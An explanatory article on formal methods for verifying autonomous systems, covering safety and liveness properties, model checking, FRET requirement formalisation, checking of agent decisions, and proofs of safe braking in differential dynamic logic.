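# Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems and the Workshops That Develop Them

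## What a formal guarantee is, and why autonomous systems are hard to verify

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a system must do and proving that it does so. Engineers apply them to hardware and conventional software, and some researchers apply them to autonomous systems, which make decisions and act without step-by-step human control, often through a physical body. Examples include driverless cars, pilotless aircraft and care robots. A software fault in such a machine can injure people, and testing covers only the situations that somebody thought to set up. A proof covers every situation that a mathematical description allows, even if there are infinitely many. Its value therefore depends on the description, and much of the work on robots goes into getting the description right or coping when it is wrong.

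*New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock, 2018) calls a method formal only if its modelling languages have both a formal syntax, which fixes which expressions are well formed, and a formal semantics, which maps each expression to a mathematical structure. Ordinary English has neither. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) points out that the requirement "A robot should not collide with obstacles" leaves open whether a collision is acceptable when the alternatives are worse. A logical formula, by contrast, is either true or false of a given run of the robot.

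### Specifications, models and properties

A delivery robot driving straight towards a wall illustrates most of the vocabulary. Its *specification*, a precise statement of what it must or must not do, might be that its distance to the wall always stays above zero. Its *model*, the mathematical description of the robot and its surroundings, contains a position, a speed v and brakes that slow the robot at a constant rate b. The *proof* is a chain of logical steps from the model to the specification. A robot braking from speed v travels v²/2b before it stops, so it never touches the wall if its controller always starts braking while the gap is still larger than v²/2b. At 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second every second, the robot needs 2 metres to stop.

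Keeping off the wall is a *safety property*, a requirement that something bad never happens. Reaching the loading bay is a *liveness property*, a requirement that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines both exactly. An execution is an infinite sequence of states, and a property is a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every execution it can produce belongs to the set. A set P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. In symbols, if σ ∉ P, then there is some i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β, where σᵢ is the first i states of σ. If the robot hits the wall, it does so at an identifiable moment, and nothing it does afterwards undoes that. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β with αβ ∈ P. However long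 the robot has wandered, it could still reach the bay. The paper also proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "stay in the corridor until you reach the bay" combines never leaving the corridor before reaching the bay with eventually reaching it.

A useful specification normally needs both a safety part and a liveness part. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) points out that code that does nothing satisfies every safety specification, as would a robot that never leaves its charger. Liveness alone requires only that the robot deliver a parcel eventually, which sets no time limit. People usually want a deadline, which is a safety property because if the robot must arrive within two minutes, an observer with a clock can detect a violation as soon as the two minutes are up.

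Large proofs need software, and that software may be wrong. A verification tool is *sound* if whatever it reports as proved is true of the model. A sound tool never passes the corridor controller when some run of the model ends in the wall. A tool is *complete* if it can prove every true property. One that returned "unknown" for everything would be sound but would prove nothing. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, note that a plain search for failures that returns "true" when it finds none is complete but not sound, because it may miss one. Soundness also covers only the model. Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be sound for a neural network in exact real-number arithmetic and still be wrong about the same network on a computer, which rounds its numbers. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 1 in double-precision arithmetic and to 0 in single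 precision.

### The general form of a guarantee

Every formal result establishes that a model satisfies a property under stated assumptions, provided the tools are correct. The corridor proof assumes that the brakes always deliver b, that the robot knows the gap exactly and that it reacts at once. Suppose the software takes half a second to react. At 2 metres per second, the robot covers another metre in that time, so it needs 3 metres to stop. If the controller brakes at 2.5 metres, which the theorem permits, the robot hits the wall. This happens even though the proof is valid, because the robot does not react at once as the proof assumes.

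Few projects set out their assumptions as fully as seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers have proved that its code implements its specification. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for ARM processors that the proof assumes are correct, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code that it leaves out. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as modelled and that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory. It depends on the proof checker being correct too, though the developers think the other assumptions are much more likely to cause trouble. The proved property may also be the wrong one. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, writes in *The Proof*, an archival page, that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

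The developers consider such a list a strength because a reviewer can examine a few specific claims instead of many thousands of lines of code. That is a fair argument for a kernel, but a robot's list also includes claims about floors, weather and how passers-by behave, which nobody can settle by reading code. Mitsch and colleagues note that formal verification can show the absence of bugs in a model, but cannot show whether the model is realistic.

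The same form lets engineers divide the work. An *assumption/guarantee specification* states that a component will provide certain properties if certain conditions hold. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026), a report on a meeting of 30 specialists, calls this a fundamental pattern. If the corridor controller assumes a distance reading accurate to 5 centimetres, the sensor's designers have to guarantee that accuracy.

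### Kinds of guarantee and the techniques behind them

Guarantees differ in how much of the model they cover, and the difference is easiest to see by asking what would refute one.

*Model checking* is an automatic search of all the states a model can reach, to see whether a property holds. The engineer supplies the model, often as a finite-state machine, and the property, often in a temporal logic (a logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually"). Because the search is automatic, Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, considers the technique relatively easy to use. The guarantee is exhaustive over a finite model, and a counterexample is a run of that model that violates the property. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) describes the forms a counterexample takes. For a safety property, it is a finite trace from the start to the bad state, such as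 a robot's moves up to a collision. For a liveness property, it is an infinite trace shaped like a lasso, with an initial stretch followed by a loop, such as a robot leaving its dock and then shuttling forever between two locked doors. The technique is limited by the number of states, which grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten yes-or-no variables give about a thousand states and forty give more than a trillion, so modellers have to leave out most of the world to keep the search feasible.

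Some failures are unlikely but not impossible, so a property such as "the gripper never drops a block" is false of any realistic model. *Probabilistic model checking* attaches probabilities to the model's transitions and computes how likely a property is to hold. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes mobile robots in offices and care homes whose control software chooses what to do next by rerunning the technique as the map of the building changes. A guarantee might be that the robot reaches a patient's room with probability at least 0.98. A counterexample would be a set of failing runs whose probabilities add up to more than 0.02, so one failed run is not enough to refute the guarantee. The modeller supplies these probabilities, and Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues caution in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) that the tool can explore a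 behaviour of the environment only if somebody has written its probability into the model.

When a model is too large to search, engineers can sample it. *Statistical model checking* runs many random simulations and estimates the probability from the results, so the guarantee comes with an error margin and a confidence level. *ActivFORMS* (2019) gives the example of an estimate within 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound in statistics, about 18,400 runs are enough for that, and halving the margin quadruples the number. The result counts against a claim if the whole interval around the estimate falls short of the required probability. *AS2FM* (2025) presents a tool for turning robot software into models that such checkers accept. In one case it reports, an assembly robot should respond correctly when a block falls from its gripper. The checker estimated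 the probability that the model did so at 0.499, which showed the designers that something was wrong without a physical test.

*Theorem proving* derives a property by logical steps that a computer checks. It manipulates symbols instead of visiting states one by one, so it can cover infinitely many states. A simulation might test an obstacle-avoidance program at a top speed of 2 metres per second, whereas the proofs by Mitsch and colleagues cover every speed v with 0 ≤ v ≤ V, for every choice of the top speed V. A counterexample would be a set of values, such as a speed, a braking rate and a reaction time, that meets all the assumptions and still leads to a collision, but the prover may not find it. A proof attempt can also stall, and the engineer then has to work out whether the theorem is false or the proof needs another idea. Luckcuck adds that theorem proving may be harder to learn than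 other techniques, and its results harder to explain to people without a mathematical background.

For neural networks, the usual proof is much narrower. In the standard problem, as Szász and colleagues describe it, the goal is to prove that every input within a small distance ε of one input x*, such as a photograph of a stop sign, receives the same label as x*. These inputs form the set {x : ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε}, and a single altered photograph in the set that the network labels differently is a counterexample. The guarantee is local, so it doesn't cover a photograph of another stop sign in the rain, which lies outside the set.

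*Runtime verification* checks a system's actual behaviour against a specification while it runs. A monitor, usually a much simpler program than the one it watches, receives events from the robot and compares them with the specification. If they conflict, it can log the violation, alert a person or, in a stronger version called runtime enforcement, block the action. The technique helps where nobody can model the environment accurately enough, so it addresses the *reality gap* between the model and the world. It uses memory and processor time, and it checks only the runs that happen. The counterexample is the robot's history up to the violation; for an enforced guarantee, it would be a forbidden action that the monitor failed to block. Under Alpern and Schneider's definitions, a monitor can detect a safety violation after finitely many steps, but however long the robot wanders, the monitor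 cannot conclude that it will never reach the bay.

### What autonomy adds

Most software works tolerably well without being proved correct. The computer scientist Tony Hoare once asked how software had become so reliable without proof. According to Gleirscher and colleagues, he and the sociologist Donald MacKenzie credited better programming languages, defensive programming, inspection and testing. MacKenzie wondered how long these methods would be enough as software grew more complex, a concern that applies to robots.

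A robot has to deal with whatever it encounters, though it knows its surroundings only in part, its sensors have blind spots and interfere with one another, and its motors wear. Luckcuck and colleagues surveyed research from 2007 to 2018 and found that some verification projects ignored the environment, while others assumed it was static and known in advance. Crude models may be more useful than they seem, though. The survey cites an experiment by Sotiropoulos and others in which a low-fidelity simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs from a robot's field tests. The result covers only bugs that the field tests found, so it leaves open how many situations appeared in neither the tests nor the simulation.

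A robot's physical motion also makes it hard to verify. A rover whose software makes ten decisions a second keeps rolling between them, which makes it a *hybrid system*, one that mixes discrete decisions with continuous motion. Mitsch and colleagues argue that verifying the software or the motion alone does not capture the robot's full behaviour, so their models combine program steps with differential equations.

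Autonomous systems are also hard to verify because they make their own decisions. When authorities certify a piloted aircraft, they assume a competent crew. Without a crew, somebody has to show that the software makes acceptable decisions, with evidence that a certifying body can use. Luckcuck and colleagues judged that the development of autonomous robots often failed to produce such evidence, and that developers had no standard guidelines for choosing a formal method. Domestic robots faced no strong certification requirements, so their makers had to win the public's trust by other means.

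Partly for such reasons, most autonomous systems in use operate in bounded settings. Farrell and colleagues observe that these systems have restricted functions or limited contact with people, and that the clearest successes are in places such as closed factories and warehouses. Bounded settings also make proofs more useful, because they help keep the proofs' assumptions true. Those assumptions may not hold on a street, so a good record in a warehouse is weak evidence of how a system would perform there.

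### Symbolic and learned autonomy

How hard it is to check a robot's decisions depends largely on how its designers built the system that makes them. *Symbolic* autonomy uses explicit statements and rules, such as "return to the dock when the battery is below 20 per cent". An engineer can read such a rule, and a model checker can work out its consequences. *Sub-symbolic*, or learned, autonomy gets its behaviour from training on data. A learned part, such as a neural network that recognises objects, is called a *learning-enabled component*. What it has learned is stored as numerical weights that nobody can read as rules.

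Symbolic systems are easier to inspect, but Luckcuck notes that somebody has to write the rules and that some problems do not reduce to rules easily. Recognising a pedestrian in a camera image is one example. Learned systems handle such problems and tend to scale better, but they are harder to inspect and even harder to specify. Farrell and colleagues give "avoid collisions with pedestrians" as an example of a requirement that is difficult to define. They also describe how a system might detect a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus and wrongly infer that a pedestrian is crossing the road.

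Luckcuck advises giving high-level decisions to symbolic components, confining learning to jobs such as vision, and designing the architecture so that a wrong output from the learned part cannot spread to the rest. This is sound advice for getting the most from current techniques, but it moves part of the difficulty from the property being proved to the assumptions behind the proof. A proof that the planner always stops for pedestrians assumes that the sensors are correct, as Luckcuck acknowledges of such checks.

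The International Workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems (FMAS) welcomes work on any formal technique for specifying, modelling or verifying autonomous systems. The ACL2 Workshop focuses on a single theorem prover, ACL2, whose users mostly verify the hardware and software on which autonomous systems depend. The *20th International Workshop on the ACL2 Theorem Prover and Its Applications* (2026) asks authors who report work with the prover to supply the proof files as well.

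## Turning requirements into formulas and checking a robot's decisions

An engineer who wants to prove something about a robot usually starts with an English sentence, such as "When a person is within 2 metres, the robot stops within 0.5 seconds." Despite its specific numbers, this sentence leaves several questions open, which the engineer has to settle before a model checker can use it.

### From a sentence to a formula

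The usual language for such requirements is *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which describes how true-or-false facts change along a run of a system. Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025), in *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, cite surveys that found LTL to be the predominant logic for robots. For example, the fact *near* might be true whenever a person is within 2 metres of the robot, and *stopped* whenever the robot's speed is zero. LTL joins facts with "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators for time. Xφ means that φ holds at the next step, Fφ that it holds now or at some later step, and Gφ that it holds now and at every later step. The formula φ U ψ means that φ holds until ψ does, and that ψ eventually holds. A weaker "until", written W, doesn't require ψ ever to hold.

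In plain LTL the requirement becomes G(near → F stopped), which a robot satisfies even if it stops an hour later. Timed versions such as *metric temporal logic* attach an interval to the operator:

G(near → F[0,0.5] stopped)

At every moment when a person is near, the robot must be stationary at some point in the next half second. This is a fair translation of the English, but probably not what the engineer wanted. The robot may start again at once, so it could creep towards the person in short bursts. "When" might also refer only to the moment the person comes near. On that reading, one brief stop is enough, however long the person stays.

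If the robot is supposed to stay still, the engineer can write:

G(near → F[0,0.5] (stopped W ¬near))

The new formula requires the robot to stop within half a second and remain stopped until the person has gone. It uses the weak "until" because, under the strong one, the robot would violate the formula if the person never left. The formula does not require the robot to stop if the person steps back within the half second, so if the distance reading flickers between 1.99 and 2.01 metres, the robot might never have to stop. The engineer could fix this by requiring the robot to wait until the person has been away for a full second, but would then have to justify that length of time.

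The formula also leaves its basic facts undefined. Somebody has to decide whether the 2 metres are measured from the robot's centre or from the tip of its outstretched arm, and whether a robot counts as stopped when its wheels are still but its arm is moving.

### Restricted English and reusable patterns

The Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) is a free NASA program that writes such formulas for engineers. They enter each requirement in FRETISH, a restricted English with a fixed order of fields: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", probability, timing and response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory. The stopping requirement could read:

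Upon person_near Robot shall within 5 ticks satisfy stopped

A tick is one step of the model's clock, which in this example lasts a tenth of a second. With *near* for person_near, the corresponding formula is:

G((¬near ∧ X near) → X F[0,5] stopped) ∧ (near → F[0,5] stopped)

It follows a template in *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026), a study of a robot that helps people get dressed. The first half covers a person who comes near during the run, and the second covers a person who is already near when the run begins, a case that is easy to forget when writing in English. If the engineer writes "whenever" instead of "upon", the requirement applies at every tick while the person is near, not only the first. Etumi and colleagues report that having to choose between such words made them consider subtle aspects of their requirements.

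NASA's list of timing words also includes "always", "never", "until" and "before". If an engineer leaves the timing blank, the default is "eventually", which allows the robot to stop an hour late. To help users notice such surprises, FRET offers a simulator and explains each formula in words and diagrams, according to *Monitoring ROS2* (2022). The paper also describes passing the same requirements to software that monitors a live robot.

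In the dressing study, two researchers translated 146 English requirements over ten weeks. The requirements came from an analysis of the robot's hazards, and an expert on the dressing task and an expert on FRET checked every translation. The team spent about ten hours asking the dressing expert what unclear phrases meant. "Timely" became 5 ticks in one requirement and 30 seconds in another, while "a high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. FRET can show that a number is missing but can't supply it, so these numbers came from the expert's experience of laboratory experiments.

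The team ended with 117 distinct requirements, partly because some of the originals required the same behaviour. Other mergers lost part of the original meaning. For example, one requirement was that the robot listen for the user's speech while playing audio, and another was that it stop the audio when the user spoke. Both became the same formula, which covers what happens after the robot detects speech but does not require it to listen.

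Chakraborty and colleagues also ran a *realisability* check, which automatically searches for sets of requirements that no robot could satisfy together. It found a real conflict. One requirement was that the robot confirm an ambiguous command immediately, which in FRET means at the same tick. Others required it to use more than one means of communication before confirming, if the spoken command was incomplete or drowned out by background noise. The robot cannot obey both rules when a command is both ambiguous and incomplete. The team proposed a new wording but did not report whether it passed the check. Several other failures arose because nobody had specified the robot's initial state, and some checks ran out of time.

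Industrial users have been positive about FRET, but the evidence is limited. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes an aircraft engine controller for which the manufacturer Collins Aerospace supplied 14 requirements and 20 test cases. Discussing them in FRET produced 42 requirements. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) records the industrial partner's comment that the tool "forces you to think about the actual meaning" of the English. This is the opinion of one partner, which used the tool alongside researchers who knew it well.

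Many requirements resemble one another, so researchers also collect *patterns*, which are formulas with blanks to fill in. Etumi and colleagues presented a catalogue for space robots at FMAS 2025. They gathered 116 requirements from 14 publications on missions such as the Mars 2020 rover and Astrobee, a robot that flies inside the International Space Station. Of these, 41 fitted patterns from earlier, general-purpose catalogues and 52 fitted variations on them, often because a requirement applied only in a certain mode of operation. The team added five patterns for moving through the phases of a mission, transmitting data, reconnecting after losing a signal, staying inside a boundary and keeping out of a zone. The reconnection pattern is G(¬connected → (reconnecting W connected)). The formula uses W, a weak "until", because a spacecraft cannot guarantee that the signal will return.

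Even specialists can misjudge these formulas. Etumi and colleagues describe their new keep-out pattern, G(moving → ¬zone), as stricter than an older pattern for a similar purpose, G(moving → G ¬zone). In the standard semantics, where G includes the present moment, the older pattern is stricter because it bans the robot from the zone forever once it has moved, whereas the new one bans it only while it is moving.

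Five experts from space agencies, industry and a university reviewed the new patterns and recognised most of them from their own projects. Almost all noted that the catalogue had no patterns for handling faults, and several said that a real robot might enter a forbidden zone for a short, tolerable time. Etumi and colleagues thought that the current FRET could not express such a limit, but the dressing study's formulas contain bounds of this kind. A limit of five ticks would be written G(zone → F[0,5] ¬zone). FRET's lack of *quantifiers*, the logical terms for "every" and "some", is a firmer restriction. The stopping requirement avoids them by referring to the nearest person, but "Every robot in the swarm stays in contact with every other" is harder to express without them.

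### Searching the states

Once the requirement is a formula, a model checker can check a design against it. Suppose the robot reads its distance sensor every three ticks, starting at tick 0, and its brakes need four ticks to stop it. A *state* of the model records whether a person is near, how long ago the robot read the sensor, how much it has slowed and how much of the five-tick deadline has passed. The checker starts from the initial states and works out every state that could come next, allowing the person to approach at any tick. It repeats this for each new state until no new ones appear. If it reaches a state in which the deadline has passed and the robot is still moving, the design violates the requirement.

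This design fails the requirement, and the checker returns the steps that led to the failure as a *counterexample trace*. At tick 0 the robot reads the sensor and nobody is near. At tick 1 a person comes within 2 metres. The robot notices at tick 3, when it next reads the sensor, and begins to brake. The deadline is tick 6, but the robot stops at tick 7, a tenth of a second late. Had the person arrived at tick 2 or tick 3, the robot would have stopped in time, so a tester who tried only those cases would have passed the design. Reading the sensor every two ticks would fix the problem, because the robot would then meet the deadline no matter when the person arrives.

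This model has at most 210 states, the product of two possibilities for the person, three for the sensor, five for the brakes and seven for the deadline. A second robot with its own sensor and pedestrian raises the limit to 210², or 44,100, and four such robots raise it to about 1.9 billion. This multiplication of states with each new part is called *state explosion*, and it is why modellers leave out so much detail. The example records "near" or "not near" instead of an exact distance, so it couldn't be used to check a requirement about slowing down gradually between 5 metres and 2.

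### Checking what an agent decides

The sensor and brakes in that example follow a fixed routine. A more autonomous robot has to choose between goals, and many researchers program the part that chooses as a *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agent. Its beliefs are stored statements about the world, which may be wrong. Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The programmer writes plans, such as "if a person is near and the robot is moving, brake", that determine what the agent does given its beliefs and goals.

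Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, propose checking the decision-making agent separately. An ordinary safety proof shows G ¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens. They instead try to prove G B ¬bad, where B means "the agent believes that", so the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. The purpose is to show that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes is unsafe. This suits systems in which the agent replaces a pilot or driver, because people then want to know whether it would make the same choices as a competent human with the same information.

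Engineers first list every kind of information the agent can receive from its sensors. A model checker then runs the agent with all possible combinations of that information, including combinations that would never occur, so the result does not depend on a model of the world. If the agent fails only in absurd situations, the engineers can add an explicit assumption that rules them out. Finally, they combine the result with separate proofs about the control system or other agents.

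Suppose a hospital robot has one plan for braking when a person is near and another for driving straight to a ward when a delivery is urgent. If the urgent plan comes first in the program, the checker will find a run in which a person is near, the delivery is urgent, and the robot drives on. This can happen without any sensor or brake failing, so hardware tests would not reveal it.

Checkers of this kind can work on the agent's actual program. For agents written in a language called Gwendolen, Agent Java PathFinder explores every way the program could run. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) notes that it checks the same code the robot will use, and does so in advance, so it does not slow the robot down. Checking the code itself removes the risk that a separate model differs from the program. However, Dennis and colleagues say that such tools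 are typically much slower than ordinary model checkers. Trying every combination of inputs adds to the work, since ten yes-or-no inputs allow about a billion sequences over three steps, though many of these lead to the same state.

The result covers the agent's decisions, not their effects. If the camera misses a person, the agent has no belief that anyone is near, and it can drive into them without violating the property. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a proof about the whole system would also rest on assumptions about the world, hidden in a large model where users might never find them. This is a good argument for checking the decisions separately, but the camera's reliability still has to be checked too.

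Home robots add a further difficulty because their owners may change the rules. The Care-O-bot is a robot assistant that researchers installed in a University of Hertfordshire house with sensors in its rooms. Groups of rules determine its behaviour, and residents can create new behaviours through an interface. In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2016) studied the component that plans and schedules the robot's actions. They modelled the robot and its surroundings in Brahms, a language for describing how people and machines work together, and a program then translated the model automatically for an existing model checker. They used four sample properties drawn from the system's requirements, which is few for a household. The automatic translation may matter more than the number of properties, because a resident's new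 rule can invalidate an earlier result, and somebody then has to run the check again. The specialists' report by Farrell and colleagues says that the wider Care-O-bot project also helped verify behaviours that users entered themselves.

### Putting numbers on failure

Some requirements allow a small chance of failure. Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a busy corridor. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.90, ends in a collision with probability 0.02 and leaves the robot stuck with probability 0.08. A stuck robot tries again with probability 0.75 and otherwise calls for rescue. The probability of a collision must be at most 0.02, a requirement that a probabilistic model checker accepts in a form such as P≤0.02 [F collision].

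At first sight the design passes, because each attempt carries exactly a 2 per cent risk. But the robot may make several attempts. Let p be the probability that a crossing ends in a collision. Either the robot collides on the first attempt, or it gets stuck, tries again and faces the same risk p as before:

p = 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.75 × p = 0.02 + 0.06p

So p = 0.02/0.94, or about 2.13 per cent, and the requirement fails. The robot gets across in 95.7 per cent of cases and needs rescue in another 2.13 per cent.

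The checker can also treat the retry as a choice and compute the best and worst results over all ways of making that choice. A robot that always tries again collides with probability 0.02/0.92, or 2.17 per cent. One that always calls for rescue collides with probability 2 per cent, which meets the limit, but it needs rescue in 8 per cent of crossings. To keep the original retry rule, the designers have to reduce the collision risk of each attempt to 1.88 per cent. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) applies this kind of calculation to BDI agents. It translates the agent's program into the language of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, and lets the running agent use the checker to compare the consequences of its options.

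The arithmetic is exact, but its inputs are usually estimates. If the 0.02 came from 20 collisions in 1,000 trials, the true figure could plausibly lie between about 1.1 and 2.9 per cent. The excess of 0.13 percentage points is much smaller than that uncertainty, so the result shows that retries add risk but not that this robot breaks the limit. The requirement also needs a unit, such as per crossing or per day. A robot that makes ten independent crossings a day, each with a 2.13 per cent risk, has about a 19 per cent chance of at least one collision that day.

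Probabilistic requirements are still a minority in published collections. Only 2 of the 116 space requirements and 10 of the 117 dressing requirements contain probabilities, although the experts who reviewed the space patterns said real requirements are rarely completely deterministic.

### Pedestrians, manners and the law

All these techniques take facts such as *near* as given. For a robot with a camera, *near* depends on recognising a person, and nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels show one. Engineers can split the requirement in two. A model checker can verify that the decision-making part stops the robot whenever the detector reports a person nearby. Engineers have to measure whether the detector recognises nearby people with the required probability, say 0.9. But a detector that reaches 90 per cent among adults in a laboratory may do worse with children or wheelchair users,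 so the figure is of little use unless engineers specify the people and conditions it covers.

*Abstract Scene Graphs* (Saxena, Westphal and Fränzle, 2025), another FMAS 2025 paper, deals with the step after recognition. A scene graph represents a traffic scene as a network whose nodes are things such as cars, lanes and obstacles, and whose edges are relations such as one car being in a certain lane. An *abstract* scene graph describes a desired kind of scene and adds conditions on the values, for example that an obstacle has zero speed and is at most 20 metres ahead. To check a real scene, software builds a concrete graph from the sensor data, looks for a part of it that matches the abstract graph and includes the car itself, and tests whether the values in that part meet the conditions.

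One example is a car that has to use the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle in its own. The paper divides the manoeuvre into five phases and sets minimum distances for the first four. While changing lanes, for instance, the car has to keep at least 30 metres from oncoming traffic and 5 metres from the obstacle. A diagram of these rules is easier to discuss with a traffic lawyer than a page of logic. Each graph describes a single moment, though, so the graphs alone don't specify the order of the phases. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) distinguishes a scene, which is a snapshot, from a scenario, which is a sequence of scenes, and uses temporal logic to describe how the relations change.

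The matching has limits that Saxena and colleagues partly acknowledge. It can be too slow for a moving car, because finding one graph inside another is NP-complete, and no known method is fast in every case. They also assume that at most one part of the scene fits the pattern. Their definition would accept a scene with one oncoming car 40 metres away and another 10 metres away, because it requires only that some match meet the conditions. Above all, the software assigns each object to a class before the check begins. If it labels a crouching child as a static obstacle, the check will approve a 2-metre gap as the car passes.

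Rules about conduct are hard to specify for a different reason. People write them for readers who know when to make exceptions. "Stay out of the oncoming lane" seems to translate to G ¬oncoming, but a car that obeyed this formula would wait behind a broken-down lorry indefinitely. The engineer can add an exception for blocked lanes, then others for police directions and ambulances, without knowing when the list is complete. Words such as "safely" also need numbers. In another of the paper's examples, a car has to leave a parking space "safely", which is defined as leaving a gap of at least 15 metres to the next vehicle approaching from behind. That vehicle would cover 15 metres in 1.8 seconds at 30 kilometres per hour, the speed limit the example assumes, and in 1.1 seconds at 50. The paper does not explain why 15 metres is enough.

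Ethical and social norms are vaguer still. Farrell and colleagues include both among the qualities that autonomous systems should have, and Luckcuck cites a survey that found ethical guidelines for AI converging on five principles, including fairness and privacy. Neither source offers a formula for them, and people who agree that a care robot should respect privacy may disagree about whether it should enter a bedroom after hearing a fall. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) lists speed limits and boundaries on where a robot may go as easier to specify. Engineers therefore have a reason to start by proving that a robot meets these requirements, but a robot that meets them can still behave badly.

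*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that a plan can satisfy a specification that misrepresents the instruction. Even a simple rule can be wrong in this way. For example, a care robot that obeyed the rule about stopping within 2 metres of a person could never hand anyone a cup of tea. The risk remains when a language model drafts the specification.

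## Proving that physical motion stays safe

The stopping robot in the last section moved in ticks, and its model recorded only whether a person was near. A car's position and speed change continuously, so a model checker cannot visit every state. To prove that the car stops in time, engineers model it as a hybrid system, using a program to describe its software and differential equations to specify how fast its position and speed change.

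### Programs that contain motion

*Differential dynamic logic* (dL) is a language for describing hybrid systems and proving properties of them. Its *hybrid programs* look like ordinary programs, except that a differential equation can be one of the instructions. Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, introduce the language with a car that has to stop at or before a line at position S. If p is the car's position, v its speed and a its acceleration, the controller is:

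(?safe; a := A) ∪ (?v = 0; a := 0) ∪ (a := −B)

The symbol := assigns a value to a variable, a semicolon separates steps that run in order, and ∪ marks a choice between options. A test such as ?safe discards every run in which the condition is false. The car may accelerate at rate A if *safe* holds, stay put if it has already stopped, or brake at rate B at any time. The program doesn't specify which option the car takes, so a proof must cover all of them. The same proof then covers every controller that uses only these options, whether it drives cautiously or aggressively.

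The motion is:

c := 0; {p′ = v, v′ = a, c′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ c ≤ ε}

A prime marks a rate of change, so position changes at rate v and speed at rate a. The variable c is a clock. The conditions after the & prevent braking from making the car roll backwards and require the controller to run again after at most ε seconds.

A star means "repeat any number of times", and [α]P means that P is true after every run of the program α. The safety theorem is then:

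start → [(control; motion)*] p ≤ S

If the starting conditions hold, the car never crosses the line. A run may end at any moment, so "after every run" means at every point in the journey.

The limits on the motion need care because they can make a valid safety proof worthless. Quesel and colleagues give the example of a cruise control model that restricts the car's motion to speeds at or below the speed limit. Anyone can then prove that the car never speeds, even if its controller always accelerates, because the model excludes all runs above the speed limit.

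### When it is still safe to accelerate

The controller above still lacks a definition of *safe*. Suppose it decides every 0.5 seconds and the car is travelling at 10 m/s, with a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s² and brakes that slow it by 5 m/s². In the worst case, the car accelerates for the full half second and only then brakes:

- While accelerating, it covers εv + Aε²/2 = 5 + 0.25 = 5.25 metres.
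- Its speed rises to v + Aε = 11 m/s.
- Braking from that speed takes 11²/(2 × 5) = 12.1 metres.

The car therefore needs 17.35 metres. With symbols in place of numbers, the same sum gives the general condition for accelerating:

S − p ≥ v²/2B + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The first term, 10 metres here, is the distance the car needs if it brakes at once. The second, 7.35 metres, is the extra distance it needs if it accelerates for another half second before braking. Quesel and colleagues warn against replacing the second term with a fixed margin, because that term grows with speed. At 30 m/s it is 21.35 metres.

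If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², the controller is still allowed to accelerate with 17.35 metres to go. The car covers 5.25 metres while accelerating to 11 m/s, then needs another 11²/(2 × 3) = 20.2 metres to stop, or about 25.4 metres in all. It crosses the line at 7 m/s and would hit a wall just behind it. The proof is still valid because it assumes the car brakes at 5 m/s².

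One remedy is to prove the theorem for the weakest braking that the engineers can guarantee. Quesel and colleagues do this with a model whose brakes may deliver anything between a minimum b and a maximum B. With b = 3 m/s², the controller does not accelerate within 25.4 metres of the line, and the theorem covers the wet road but not ice. At 1 m/s² the car would need almost 66 metres, and a controller that always allowed for ice would be very slow in traffic. Someone therefore has to decide which conditions b should cover, because the proof does not determine its value.

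A robot must keep a greater distance from obstacles that move. Mitsch and colleagues assume only that an obstacle has a known top speed, and add the distance it could cover while the robot is stopping. For a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s towards the car in the example, which takes up to 2.7 seconds to stop, this adds about 4 metres. Their theorem guarantees *passive safety*, meaning that the robot is standing still if a collision happens. Because a robot could satisfy this by stopping right in front of a cyclist, they also proved a stronger property, *passive friendly safety*, under which the robot leaves the obstacle enough room to brake. This proof needs further assumptions about the cyclist's reaction time and brakes.

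### Invariants instead of solutions

The safety theorem covers any number of control decisions, so a prover cannot go through them one at a time. It relies on an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and that every round of control and motion preserves. The requirement p ≤ S is not an invariant. A car 1 metre short of the line at 10 m/s satisfies it, but will soon violate it. A condition that does work is:

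p + v²/2B ≤ S

The invariant p + v²/(2B) ≤ S means that the car still has room to stop. It must be true at the start, and it implies p ≤ S because v²/(2B) is never negative. The harder task is to show that each round preserves it.

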